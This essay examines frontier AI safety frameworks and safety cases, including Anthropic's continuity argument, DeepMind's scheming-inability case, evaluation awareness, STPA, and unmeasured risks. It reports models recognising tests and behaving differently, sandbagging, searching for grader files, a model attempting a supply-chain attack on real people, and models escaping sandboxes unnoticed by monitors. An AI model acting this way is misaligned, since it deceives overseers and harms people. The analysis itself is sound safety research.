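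AI can also influence people for the better. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Most people would call that an improvement and can cite evidence about the conspiracies to defend that judgement. It is harder to judge a chatbot that makes its users less religious or more ambitious, since no evidence settles what they ought to value.

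A good study would follow the same people for years, which Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations did not do. Researchers could randomly give some volunteers an AI assistant and compare their values with those of the other volunteers. The comparison would separate the assistant's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. But it would underestimate the effect on a whole society, because the people without assistants would still read AI-written articles and talk to friends who use AI. The results would also arrive several model generations too late to affect the release of the model in the study.

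### The argument from continuity with past models

Safety documents mostly cover change between model generations. In an appendix to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that experience with Claude Opus 4.5 gave some reassurance about Opus 4.6, because the two were similar in training and ability. People had used Opus 4.5 very widely, and many researchers had searched it for dangerous goals without finding any.

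Anthropic drew three conclusions from this. Opus 4.5 had been bad at scheming subtly when testers tried to make it scheme, so a slightly more capable model probably could not scheme subtly enough to defeat all of the company's tests. Past models had behaved much the same in use as in testing, which suggested that the tests were fairly comprehensive. And since Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in real use, it had probably not sabotaged the evaluations of Opus 4.6 that it helped to run and score. This last argument only supplemented human review of Opus 4.5's evaluation work.

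Anthropic limited the argument, calling it "not a fully general form of argument". It holds only if the previous model is similar to the new one, is not dramatically less capable, and has shown no significant warning signs despite close attention. Even then, someone could have poisoned the new model's training data.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion that the risk was very low but doubts this part of the reasoning. Anthropic had privately told METR how the training of the two models differed, and METR considered the differences too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to provide strong assurance. METR asked for experimental evidence, such as earlier cases in which similar changes in training had not strongly affected alignment.

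Anthropic used this argument both before and after the February report. Anthropic (2025) included an appendix on continuity in its pilot report about Claude Opus 4. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the gain in capability was larger than in previous releases. In August, it again cited experience with prior models as one reason to think that its newest models were not pervasively misaligned. By then, it could compare Model 2 with Mythos 5, a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A large gain in capability can therefore weaken the argument for one model but give the next a more capable predecessor to be compared with.

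### Circumstances that would undermine the February argument

Anthropic also published a table of 13 claims on which its February assessment of sabotage risk depended, each with examples of what would call it into doubt. None of these would automatically stop a release, but each would require more investigation and evidence before Anthropic could apply the same reasoning to a new model. Three of the claims show how much depends on the baseline:

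| Claim | What would call it into doubt | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | At least 5 times as many reinforcement learning episodes, or pretraining gains equivalent to 5 times the computing power | The previous substantially deployed model that the report covers |
| The model has no new abilities that would defeat the audit | A gain in reasoning equal to at least three months of progress at the early-2025 rate | Claude Opus 4.6 |
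| Every widely used model has had an alignment audit | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model, except after a very small "patch" | The model that Anthropic last evaluated |

For the first claim, suppose Opus 4.6 was trained on 1 million reinforcement learning episodes (an invented figure). A successor trained on 5 million would meet the condition, but one trained on 4 million would not. The wording then allows two readings. If the report covers the 4-million-episode successor, the next model could use almost 20 million episodes without meeting the condition. If it covers only the models that existed in February, the limit stays at 5 million.

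The limit on reasoning is measured from a fixed baseline, Opus 4.6. If one new model is two months ahead of Opus 4.6 and the next is two months ahead of that model, the second new model meets the condition because it is four months ahead of the baseline.

The exemption for patches applies to training runs that use less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to fine-tune a previously evaluated model, provided Anthropic has good reason to expect no substantial change in the behaviours that matter. A single 4 per cent patch could qualify. If engineers then add another 4 per cent patch, they are changing a model that nobody has evaluated, so a strict reader would ask for a new audit, though someone who considered each patch separately might not.

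METR mostly accepted Anthropic's list but thought the assessment should also be called into question if another major AI developer used Claude at scale, since that company might have weaker safeguards. The table also claims that no major government relies heavily on Claude for important decisions, which is the closest the list comes to addressing changes in people. Anthropic doesn't say how much reliance counts as heavy, so a ministry that consults Claude a little more each year has no obvious point at which to warn anyone.

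### How small steps can add up

Several of these conditions are designed to detect sudden change, and gradual change could escape them. In an example with invented numbers, an audit finds that the original model misleads users in 2 per cent of test conversations. Reviewers accept a new model if its rate is no more than 0.5 percentage points above its predecessor's and its training used less than 5 times as many episodes.

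| Model | Training episodes, compared with the original | Misleads users | Within both limits? | Below a fixed limit of 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1× | 2.0% | – | Yes |
| Release 1 | 3× | 2.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Release 2 | 9× | 2.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Release 3 | 27× | 3.2% | Yes | No |
| Release 4 | 81× | 3.6% | Yes | No |

After four releases, the model has had 81 times as much training and misleads users nearly twice as often, but no single step was large enough to cause concern. A fixed limit of 3 per cent would have caught the change at the third release.

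Anthropic's actual table would probably work better than the review process in this example. The fixed limit on reasoning would catch accumulated gains in that ability, and Anthropic expects to audit nearly every new model. But for behaviour, the table refers to "major new concerning findings" and to results "qualitatively similar" to those of Opus 4.6, without numbers. Reviewers could describe each model in the example as similar to the last. They would be more likely to notice the trend if they compared each model's results with those of the original model.

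Anthropic has also used a moving baseline. In February it audited a version of Opus 4.6 that it had trained to refuse fewer requests. It found mild to moderate declines in many character traits, but noted that the scores were within the range of Claude models from the previous nine months. A strict rule that scores must stay within that range would prevent the steady rise in the example, because no new model could score worse than the worst recent one. But if one unusually bad model got through, later models could match it and still look normal, and each would keep the range wide for another nine months.

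### Audits against a fixed standard

The best reply to this worry is that Anthropic also runs an alignment audit, rather than judging a model only by its resemblance to earlier ones. Repeated audits against the same standard would reveal accumulated change, and they can even work better than checks between neighbouring models. If each audit in the example used 1,000 conversations, a difference of up to about 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance. Reviewers couldn't reliably detect any one step of 0.4 points, but they would probably notice the total rise of 1.6 points.

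To track value drift from one model to the next, a developer has to keep the old tests and run them on every new model without using them in training. Anthropic generates many of its test scenarios afresh each time, which makes it harder for a model to learn the answers but also makes scores from different years harder to compare. A developer could use both kinds of test and keep some old scenarios secret. Even secret tests would become less useful if newer models were better at recognising them as tests.

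The graders' standards have to stay the same too, but a Claude grader's standards can change with its training. The version of Opus 4.6 that refuses less often was much more tolerant of models that cooperated with harmful requests when Anthropic asked it to grade them. Anthropic doesn't generally use such versions as graders, but an ordinary new model might also become more tolerant, and the change would be harder to notice. One safeguard would be to have each new grader rescore old transcripts that people have already judged.

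The company must also be willing to enforce the standard when a model fails. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find some other reason to ignore the result. Some revisions are sensible, because a standard written in 2026 may contain mistakes. If Anthropic published each revision and scored a few older models under the old and new versions, readers could tell whether the models had improved or the standard had become easier to meet.

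In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic replaced the table of circumstances with a statement that it would probably redo its analysis for new training runs that could plausibly change its assessment. This could lead to more frequent reviews than the table required, but it gives outsiders no specific condition to check. The update also shows why stable behaviour would not be enough to keep risk from rising. Mythos Preview appeared better aligned than any earlier Claude model, but Anthropic judged that it posed a higher risk because it was more capable.

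## A safety case for scheming, and a revision that lists its own doubts

A model schemes when it pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides what it is doing. Greater ability can make even a well-aligned model riskier. In 2025, Google DeepMind used the reverse reasoning to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe. If the model was bad at scheming, it could do little harm that way, whatever its aims were.

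Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at DeepMind made this argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Six outside reviewers then examined it for three months, each working about one day a week, and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. They praised DeepMind for explaining its reasoning unusually clearly and releasing its tests, but found important gaps.

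### DeepMind's argument

The argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness has three parts: knowing how developers typically train, deploy and oversee language models, using those facts to achieve something in the current situation, and looking for new information about it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness.
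2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The logic is valid. If severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, and the model lacks at least one of them, then it will not cause severe harm. DeepMind also avoids having to show that the model has no hidden aims, which nobody knows how to do. It only needs to measure two abilities, which researchers can build tests for.

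To support the first premise, DeepMind described how a model could do damage by sabotaging code, research or decisions. It also compared models with employees, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, and that a model under similar oversight would therefore need comparable skill.

The second premise rests on two sets of tests. One measured stealth and compared models' scores with people's. The other measured whether a model would work out enough about its own setting to remove limits on what it could do. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently match the most skilled people at stealth, and current models did not reliably remove the limits. DeepMind concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, and expected the same of its immediate successors for the next four months.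 The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had meant it only as research.

### From poor test scores to a claim about harm

The reviewers judged DeepMind's evidence by how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model was bad at stealth and situational awareness as DeepMind had tested them. The safety case needs the claim that the model lacks these abilities in real use, and the reviewers found only weak support for that, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

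An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a model without the abilities fails the tests 95 per cent of the time, and a model with them fails 10 per cent of the time. Someone who initially sees a 20 per cent chance that a model has the abilities should lower that to about 3 per cent if it fails. But if there is a 50 per cent chance that a capable model would fail on purpose, capable models fail 55 per cent of the time, and the same result lowers the estimate only to about 13 per cent.

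DeepMind needs the model to lack only one of the two abilities. This leaves less margin for error than it appears to, because a model that recognised the tests could deliberately fail both sets.

The first premise concerns what severe harm requires, so no test score can support it. The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused great damage without stealth. In two such cases, a single bad change got past the ordinary checks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

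CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion, which the reviewers used as the financial threshold for severe harm. They had to choose a threshold because DeepMind had not defined the term. Both events were accidents, but they are still relevant to DeepMind's argument about scheming because a misaligned model could make the same kind of change on purpose. It would have to conceal its intention only until the update went out. That takes some stealth, though not obviously as much as the most skilled human saboteurs have.

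It is also doubtful that a model needs situational awareness to be dangerous. In July 2026, during a hacking test by AISI, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the conditions in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation, and attacked them. In other runs it attacked even though it said, when researchers asked it directly, that doing so would harm real people. The incident was an attempt and not a severe harm, but it suggests that poor situational awareness can itself be dangerous.

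### Models' awareness of tests since 2025

DeepMind's evidence was bound to become outdated, because developers want their models to have some of these abilities. An agent that understands its surroundings, for example, is more useful. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make the tests themselves unreliable. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators will need access to models' internal workings to counter it.

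*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that models' awareness of being tested had risen from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. Models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they added it. A model that notices it is being tested will therefore probably look safer than it is.

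A year later, Anthropic found that evaluation awareness had influenced a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. An investigator with tools for examining a model's internal workings reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower their confidence in the audit, or by how much.

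AISI published its own findings on 2 December 2026 in a technical report and a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

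These percentages come from different tests and count different things, so they do not form a single trend. Models are tested constantly, so it is reasonable for them to consider whether a situation is a test. Behaving differently because of the answer is more worrying.

AISI also tested stealth more directly, by having models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for models AISI had tested before. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated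 actions.

In another test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps. AISI estimates that the hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest that earlier models could solve. The result makes it harder for any developer to argue, as Anthropic did in August, that strong covert capabilities are unlikely. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

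DeepMind may still have been right about Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a developer making the same argument about a model from late 2026 would have trouble defending the second premise, and any poor test scores it found would be weaker evidence than such scores were in 2025.

### Rebuilding the case for a fictional company

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Barrett had led the outside review. Their example is an imagined company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

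DeepMind's case fitted RobotCorp badly. DeepMind had assumed the kind of oversight that exists inside Google, which a customer does not get by buying the model. DeepMind had also considered only severe harm, while RobotCorp wants to avoid any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million.

Barrett and colleagues set a target for the chance that the agent causes such harm over three months, and divided it between human malice, mistakes and scheming:

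1/20,000 (malice) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming) = 1/10,000

The sum is correct, but nobody can measure the chance of harmful scheming anywhere near that precisely. Barrett and colleagues concede, in a list of doubts about their own case, that they have not derived the overall target from anything.

#### How they collected the doubts

Safety engineers call a stated reason to doubt a claim in a safety case a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. The CrowdStrike update is a rebutting defeater for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. An undercutting defeater only weakens the grounds for believing the claim. The possibility of sandbagging is an example, because a model that fails a test on purpose gets the same score as one that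 cannot pass it.

According to Gohar (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, engineers generally search for defeaters without a structured method. Barrett and colleagues follow *Assurance 2.0* (2020), in which Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend making the search systematic and recording it in the safety case, much as engineers keep a log of hazards. They used four sources:

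- checks on whether each step of the argument followed logically;
- doubts that DeepMind and the outside reviewers had already raised;
- a group brainstorm;
- problems they noticed while drafting the case.

They also looked for simplifications that the argument depended on. One was the assumption that stealth in a person is equivalent to stealth in an AI system, which they recorded as a defeater because they found too little evidence for it. When they compared their case with British government guidance on human insiders, they realised that they had not considered whether an AI system might influence employees to do harm.

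The resulting table contains 18 defeaters, each with a status and a severity. Three of them, in plainer words, are:

| Doubt | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A model that understands its situation could recognise the tests and change its behaviour | Open | High for the inability argument |
| An AI system might act faster than its overseers can respond, whether or not it is stealthy | Acknowledged, unresolved | High |
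| Continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee | Open | High, and better evidence or arguments cannot resolve it |

The last doubt comes closest to gradual disempowerment and value drift. Barrett and colleagues attach it to the claim that RobotCorp has identified all the remaining risks. No test of the model could settle this doubt, but the safety case still lists it with a high severity. Under OpenAI's measurability criterion, a hazard like this would not get a threshold.

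#### Why they would drop the inability argument

Eleven of the 18 defeaters concern the inability argument. Barrett and colleagues kept it as additional support but expect to remove it from any future version. They say its central terms are too vague and the test evidence is weak. The human scores on DeepMind's stealth tests were noisy, and on two of the five tasks the comparison between the model and people was reversed. Keeping the argument also made their case inconsistent, because they drew confidence from reasoning they described elsewhere as flawed.

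According to the revised case, DeepMind's argument was probably never purely about inability, since it also depended on oversight. The revision also expects inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models, and cites the stealth and situational awareness of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident. It relies mainly on other safeguards around the agent.

A real inability argument would hold wherever people used the model, so thousands of customers could rely on the same one. Dropping it means each customer has to design its own safeguards and show that they work, which Barrett and colleagues found difficult even for an imaginary company.

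### How much doubt is too much

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), engineers can refute a defeater, reduce the problem it points to, or accept it as a remaining risk. The paper's method sets no general threshold for how much evidence is enough, presumably because this depends on how dangerous the system is. The reviewers of DeepMind's case were stricter. They wrote that nobody can accept the remaining risks while a safety case has unmitigated defeaters, so by their standard RobotCorp could not use the agent yet.

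Counting defeaters doesn't show how safe a system is, because a case with 18 may describe a safer system than a case with three if its writers searched more thoroughly. Barrett and colleagues warn against treating an open defeater as evidence that a case will fail, but readers may do so anyway. A developer that publishes a long list would then look worse than a careless competitor that publishes a short one. The severity labels are no easier to use, because readers can't compare "high" with a limit of 1 in 40,000.

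Barrett and colleagues dealt with the problem by having RobotCorp's chief executive decide only whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence, and leave approval of the agent for later. Open doubts are easier to accept at that stage because a mistake costs only money. A frontier developer could do something similar by releasing a model to a small group first. But someone eventually has to decide on full deployment, and the doubt about employees' behaviour will still be unresolved.

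Barrett and colleagues would also have the decision-maker write down which parts of the safety case they do not understand and whether the decision depends on those parts. The decision-maker must also justify framing the decision around one risk rather than another. As a trial, Barrett and colleagues applied the method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues against developing superintelligent AI. They suggest that a government persuaded by the book should still explain why it is concentrating on loss of control rather than on misuse or slow disempowerment. The decision-maker would then have to at least mention an unmeasured hazard before setting it aside. They have not yet tested whether such statements reveal how well a decision-maker understands a case.

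### Starting from the loss

People usually look for defeaters to claims already in a safety case, so they may miss a hazard that no claim mentions. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts instead from the outcomes people want to avoid. Engineers use it in aviation, car-making and the railways, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes using it for AI. Frontier developers mostly describe less structured methods, such as workshops and expert forecasts.

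In STPA, a loss is any outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Neither definition requires a test, and a hazard can arise even if every component works as intended, because the method treats accidents as failures of control. It has four stages:

1. List the losses and the hazards that lead to them, and reverse each hazard to get a constraint that the system must satisfy.
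2. Map who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. For each control action, consider four ways it could be unsafe: nobody takes it, someone takes it and thereby causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

One possible loss is that people can no longer correct an AI-run institution. In a pensions agency where AI decides nearly all claims, one hazard would be that no member of staff can decide a claim without the AI. The corresponding constraint would be that the agency must always have enough trained people to handle urgent claims by hand.

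The map comes next. Parliament makes the rules, a minister instructs the head of the agency, and the head can suspend the AI. Feedback reaches them through appeals, audits and performance reports. If the AI also writes the performance reports, the map shows a weakness, because the people who are supposed to correct the AI's mistakes depend on the AI to learn about them.

In the third stage, an analyst would consider how suspending the AI could go wrong:

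| Type of unsafe action | Example in the pensions agency |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The head leaves the AI running despite thousands of wrong decisions |
| Taking it causes a hazard | The head suspends the AI, payments stop, and parliament abolishes the power to suspend it |
| Wrong time or order | The head suspends the AI after the last experienced staff have left |
| Wrong duration | The head restarts the AI before anyone has found the fault |

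The last stage is to look for causes. The head might leave the AI running because its reports show no errors, because the supplier charges for interruptions, or because the minister fears missed payments. All of this can happen even if the AI is not misaligned.

The analysis does not depend on any existing test, but it suggests several things to measure. The agency could count the staff who can decide claims by hand, check a sample of the AI's reports against the original files, and time how long it takes to resume payments after a suspension. These measurements concern the agency more than the model, so the agency would have to make most of them, though a developer could require some as a condition of sale.

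Mylius finds that STPA can reveal causes of harm that less structured methods may miss, and recommends adding it to capability thresholds and evaluations. A pilot study at Google provides some evidence that it is worth the effort. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known about them earlier. But the study concerned the reliability of Google's services, where engineers can readily recognise a failure, whereas people may disagree about whether they have lost the ability to correct an institution.

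STPA also identifies many possibilities without estimating how likely they are. An analyst studying an institution with 50 control actions would have 200 combinations to consider, many of which would turn out not to matter. Someone would have to decide, largely by judgement, which to take seriously.

Even a long list can be incomplete, because STPA finds only hazards that lead to a loss somebody has named. A pensions agency would probably name late payments and fraud, but might never think of parliament's loss of control over the agency. The analyst's choice of boundary matters too. In Kulveit and colleagues' theory, institutions keep using AI partly because their competitors do, and an analysis of one agency would miss that pressure. An analyst could draw the boundary around the whole economy, but the map would then have millions of controllers and nobody in overall charge.

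## Whether the arguments discount what they cannot measure

Each method described so far starts from a list of hazards or losses, and nobody can prove that such a list is complete. If the people who wrote the list assume nothing about what they left off, their argument is merely narrow. But if they treat the missing hazards as small because nobody has measured them, they are discounting those hazards, and their conclusion will sound safer than their evidence allows.

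### Seven documents compared

Companies, lawmakers and researchers have handled untested risks differently. The table compares seven of their documents, including the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Document | How a risk gets in | What happens to a risk without a test | Is completeness claimed? | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | It meets five criteria, including measurability | At most it becomes a Research Category, with no threshold | No, but OpenAI believes that only a limited number of capabilities could pose new severe risks | A periodic review, or "significant new information" |
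| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Google finds a "main foreseeable" path from the model to severe harm | Google may set a level anyway, as it did for manipulation; otherwise the risk has no level | No | Google's continuing research into other kinds of risk |
| Anthropic's 2026 risk reports | Anthropic judges its likely damage, AI's role and the historical record | Anthropic rates it by judgement if it is a priority, and otherwise gives no rating | Yes, for misalignment | The next report, due within three to six months |
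| European code of practice | It is one of four fixed risks, or the developer finds it systemic | The developer must still estimate it, monitor it and decide whether it is acceptable | No, but the developer must explain how it looked for risks | An objection from the AI Office, or a change in conditions the developer relied on |
| California's SB 53 | It fits the legal definition | The developer describes how it assesses the risk | No | An amendment by the Legislature |
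| DeepMind's scheming safety case | DeepMind chose one risk in advance | DeepMind tested two abilities instead of the model's aims | Yes, for scheming: severe harm requires both abilities | A more capable model, or the end of a four-month period |
| The revised case for RobotCorp | It comes from malice, mistakes or scheming | It can stay in the case as an open doubt, with a severity | No, and the doubt about remaining risks is itself on the list | New evidence before the company approves the agent |

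Only OpenAI requires a hazard to be measurable before including it. Anthropic, the European drafters and the RobotCorp case all allow for hazards that nobody can test.

The column on completeness is more worrying, because most of the answers are "no" and companies still use their frameworks to decide whether to release a model. Google considers a model's risk acceptable if its assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the listed capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. That follows only if the listed levels cover every ability that matters, and Google does not claim that they do.

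The people who wrote the list usually also decide when to reconsider it. Google, for example, will update its approach "as appropriate". This is a weak safeguard against an untested risk, because people are unlikely to find significant new information if nobody is looking for it.

### How an untested hazard loses weight

Imagine that a researcher at an AI company suspects that the company's models are slowly weakening people's influence over public institutions. She has an argument but no test. Her concern could lose weight at five points before the company decides on a release:

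1. Entry criteria: the team in charge of the framework explains that a risk needs a capability test before it can have a threshold. Hers goes on a list for further research.
2. Scope: the release report covers only severe risks from the model's capabilities, and a footnote says that other teams handle the rest. In the summary for the board, "acceptable within this scope" becomes "acceptable".
3. Completeness by judgement: the safety team writes that its threat models cover nearly all the relevant risk. Outside experts agree, but the team had asked them to comment on its own list.
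4. Absence of evidence: a board member asks about public institutions. The team replies that it has seen no sign of harm, but it has not looked for any.
5. Unit of analysis: someone points out that competitors sell similar models, so this one will make very little difference.

In this example, the company releases the model as if the risk were small, although nobody argues that it is and nobody acts in bad faith.

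Cohere, another AI company, uses similar entry criteria. According to Stelling and colleagues, it excludes nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk that a model replicates itself, because studies of how likely they are have "limited" methodological maturity. But a risk could still be large even if the studies of it are immature.

Finding no sign of harm is evidence against it if someone has looked properly. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a harm is under way, and a study that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the study would detect the harm nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If it would detect the harm only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. If nobody does a study, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

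Comparisons with other companies' models are also common. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other publicly available models can do, because a release probably adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already available. This reasoning is sound for one release, but small increases in risk can compound over many. If ten companies in turn each release a model that is 5 per cent riskier than the last, each can call its contribution small, yet together they raise the risk by 63 per cent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk increases across the industry without anyone detecting it. California's single-incident rule can have a similar effect, because it treats a slow harm as separate events that are each too small to count.

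### How much the unexamined share matters

Let c be the chance that the hazards a developer has examined will cause a catastrophe in a given year, and let s be the share of the total risk that those hazards make up. Then:

total risk = c ÷ s

The table uses a value of 1 per cent for c. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Share of the risk examined (s) | Examined risk (c) | Total risk (c ÷ s) | Unexamined risk |
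|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 5% | 4% |

Better tests can give the developer a more precise value for c, but that hardly helps if it does not know s. Suppose it knows only that c is between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent and that s is between 0.2 and 0.9. The total could then be anywhere from 1 to 5.5 per cent. Learning that c is exactly 1 per cent would only narrow the range to between 1.1 and 5 per cent. If the developer instead learned that s was 0.5, the range would shrink to between 1.8 and 2.2 per cent, even with no better estimate of c.

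Using an average value for s understates the expected total risk. If the three shares in the table are equally likely, their average is 0.53, which gives a total risk of 1.9 per cent. The average of the three totals is higher, at 2.7 per cent, because a low share raises the total by more than a high share lowers it.

The share also changes when safeguards work. In the first row, the examined hazards make up 90 per cent of the total. If the developer reduces the risk from those hazards to a tenth, the total falls from 1.1 to 0.2 per cent, but the examined hazards now make up less than half of the remaining risk. The developer could then no longer truthfully say that its list covers the vast majority of the risk.

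The share of total risk that a safety case examines matters for any limit on that total. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, in which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. If an AI developer adopted the 1 in 10,000 limit and estimated the risk it had examined at 1 in 20,000, it would meet the limit only if that risk made up at least half of the total.

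Using the formula requires putting different harms on one scale, which is difficult when some involve deaths and others a loss of political influence. The formula also doesn't provide a value for s, and a critic who says 0.2 may have no better evidence than a company that says 0.9. But a company that treats its examined risk as the total is implicitly setting s to 1.

### The evidence against the companies

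The most detailed evidence about company frameworks comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, who scored twelve companies. They rated each criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (an exemplary commitment). Two researchers assigned the initial scores, two others checked them for consistency, and the team published the reasoning behind each score.

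The median score for identifying risks was 16 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 32 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 47 per cent, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors. Copying would help little with finding unknown risks, because eight companies scored zero on this and the other four scored only 10 per cent.

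Companies also rarely explained why they had left a risk out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10 per cent for this. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including risks, but did not say which criteria the excluded risks failed to meet. OpenAI had been more open about possible gaps in an early version of its framework, where it called its categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a workstream to look for new ones.

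Some of these scores are out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and Google has since said it continues to assess whether severe risks may arise in other areas. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, although G42 scored only 17 per cent for identifying risks. More importantly, a low score for explaining why risks were excluded is not evidence that those risks are large.

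#### Who chooses the hazards

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, ask who should decide which hazards a safety case covers. They note that definitions limited to catastrophe leave out other harms of misalignment. A model that flatters its users, for example, could amplify bias or cause psychological harm.

They also describe a problem with multiplying probability by severity. If existential catastrophe or total disempowerment counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it gives an infinite risk. British safety regulation avoids this by requiring operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator can stop adding precautions when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This could help with an unmeasured hazard, because a developer can often see that a precaution is cheap and sensible without knowing the exact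 probability of the harm.

The safety case that these critics sketch also has the problem of completeness. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it supports this claim by examining two hazards: weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The critics offer the sketch as a basic illustration, and a real case would presumably cover more. But someone who accepted both arguments would still have no reason to rule out a catastrophe of some other kind.

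#### Listed risks and total risk

The harshest criticism is in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. It argues that companies identify individual risks when they should be estimating the total, and that their frameworks falsely assume any risk they do not address is small enough to leave out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay but does not necessarily share its authors' views.

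The best example Collman and colleagues give is persuasion. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that persuasion was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". It also promised in that policy to make a compelling case that none of the threat models it had not evaluated represented "a substantial amount of risk". They point out that a lack of understanding did not justify leaving persuasion out, as a well-supported estimate that it posed very little risk would have.

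They contrast AI companies with two older industries. The law requires nuclear plant operators to understand their plants well enough, and build in enough backups, that staff can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. In the petroleum industry, a risk counts as known only once the company has formally documented it, along with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's explicit acceptance of it. After accidents and near misses, investigators try to turn unknown risks into known ones.

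The nuclear comparison sets a standard but doesn't show AI developers how to meet it. Engineers know the physics of a reactor and have decades of operating records, while AI developers cannot yet explain much of what their models do. Collman and colleagues take this as a reason to stop. They think superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, and a reader who disagrees may not agree that developers should stop. The petroleum practice of having a named manager sign for a risk is easier to adopt because it requires no new science.

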